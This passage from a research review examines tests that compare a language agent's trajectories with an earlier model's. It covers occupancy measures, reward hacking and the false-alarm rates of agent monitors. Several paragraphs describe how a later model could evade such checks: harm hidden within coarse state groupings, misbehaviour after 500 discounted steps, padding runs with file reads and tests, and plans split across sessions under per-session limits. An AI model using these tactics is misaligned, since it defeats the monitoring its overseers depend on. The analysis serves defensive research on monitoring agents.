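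This evidence also doesn't transfer directly to language agents. Everything in an agent's context is part of its state, so states almost never repeat. If the examiner treats each full history as a separate state, the ratio of occupancies is the running likelihood ratio, which the examiner can compute exactly from the two models' probabilities. Occupancy measures add something only when the examiner groups histories into broader states, such as "the tests pass" or "the agent has administrator access", and the examiner then has to estimate the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues did this by training a second network to distinguish between the two policies' state visits.

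Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this method's worst-case guarantee weak and find that robustness depends heavily on accurate occupancy estimates. Their own method trains a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. They also show that the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be where the reference policy never goes.

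A later model could exploit the grouping by doing harm in ways that the examiner's list of states doesn't distinguish. It could also exploit the discount. With γ at 0.99, the 500th step has less than 1% of the weight of the first, so a model that behaves normally for 500 steps can then do almost anything with little effect on the measurement.

### False alarms from ordinary habits

Published detectors for agents usually learn from harmless trajectories or labelled attacks and errors, not from an earlier model's probabilities. But their false alarm rates roughly indicate how often a trajectory test would reject harmless work.

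*TraceAegis*, by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a test against normal behaviour. It learns from harmless runs which tools an agent uses, in what order and under what conditions, and treats tools as interchangeable if their order doesn't matter. It then flags runs that break the pattern. The researchers tested it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. A language model checked the conditions, and the choice of model made a large difference. The published precision and recall imply false-alarm rates between 1% and 36%. At the 1% rate, the system caught 86% of abnormal runs.

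Harmless habits can cause many false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that flagged 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions from 13 models. On these sessions, the detector effectively checked only whether an agent had consulted its memory before sending a message, so its error rate depended on each model's habits. Zavrak's main detector flagged 10.7% of harmless sessions, and simpler classifiers flagged between 7% and 31%. Zavrak also cites an earlier system with a false-alarm rate of 66.7%.

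When real attacks are rare, even a moderate false-positive rate makes most alarms false. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. None of the detectors they trained on one collection of trajectories did better than chance on another, although one of these designs had an AUC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection.

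A rule about earlier models could raise even more alarms, because it would flag unfamiliar behaviour as well as attacks. Badertdinov and Golubev compared agents on six measures of how they work, such as how many commands they issue and how often they run tests. When one agent's runs were split in half, the two halves differed clearly on at least one measure in 30.5% of comparisons, and on at least three in 0.78%. Among pairs of different models with nearly equal success rates, 96.7% differed on at least three. A test that required at least three differences would therefore reject nearly every other model, but almost never the earlier model's own work.

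False alarms are also more disruptive for agents than for texts. A developer can replace a rejected text with one from the earlier model, but an agent may be halfway through moving a database when the alarm comes. The earlier model would then have to continue from a state it might never have created. *TrajAD* proposes going back to the step before the error and trying again, which works only if the agent can undo what it has done since. The system also has to find the right step. A model trained for this task identified both the faulty step and its content in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models of similar size without that training.

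A later model could still game a score that covers whole trajectories. It could match the earlier model's averages by adding file reads and test runs, since Badertdinov and Golubev's measures don't record what it reads or whether its changes are sound. It could also spread a plan over several sessions, leaving files in each for the next to use. If the examiner restarts the likelihood ratio every session, ten sessions that each stop just below a limit of 100 can have a combined ratio of nearly 10²⁰.
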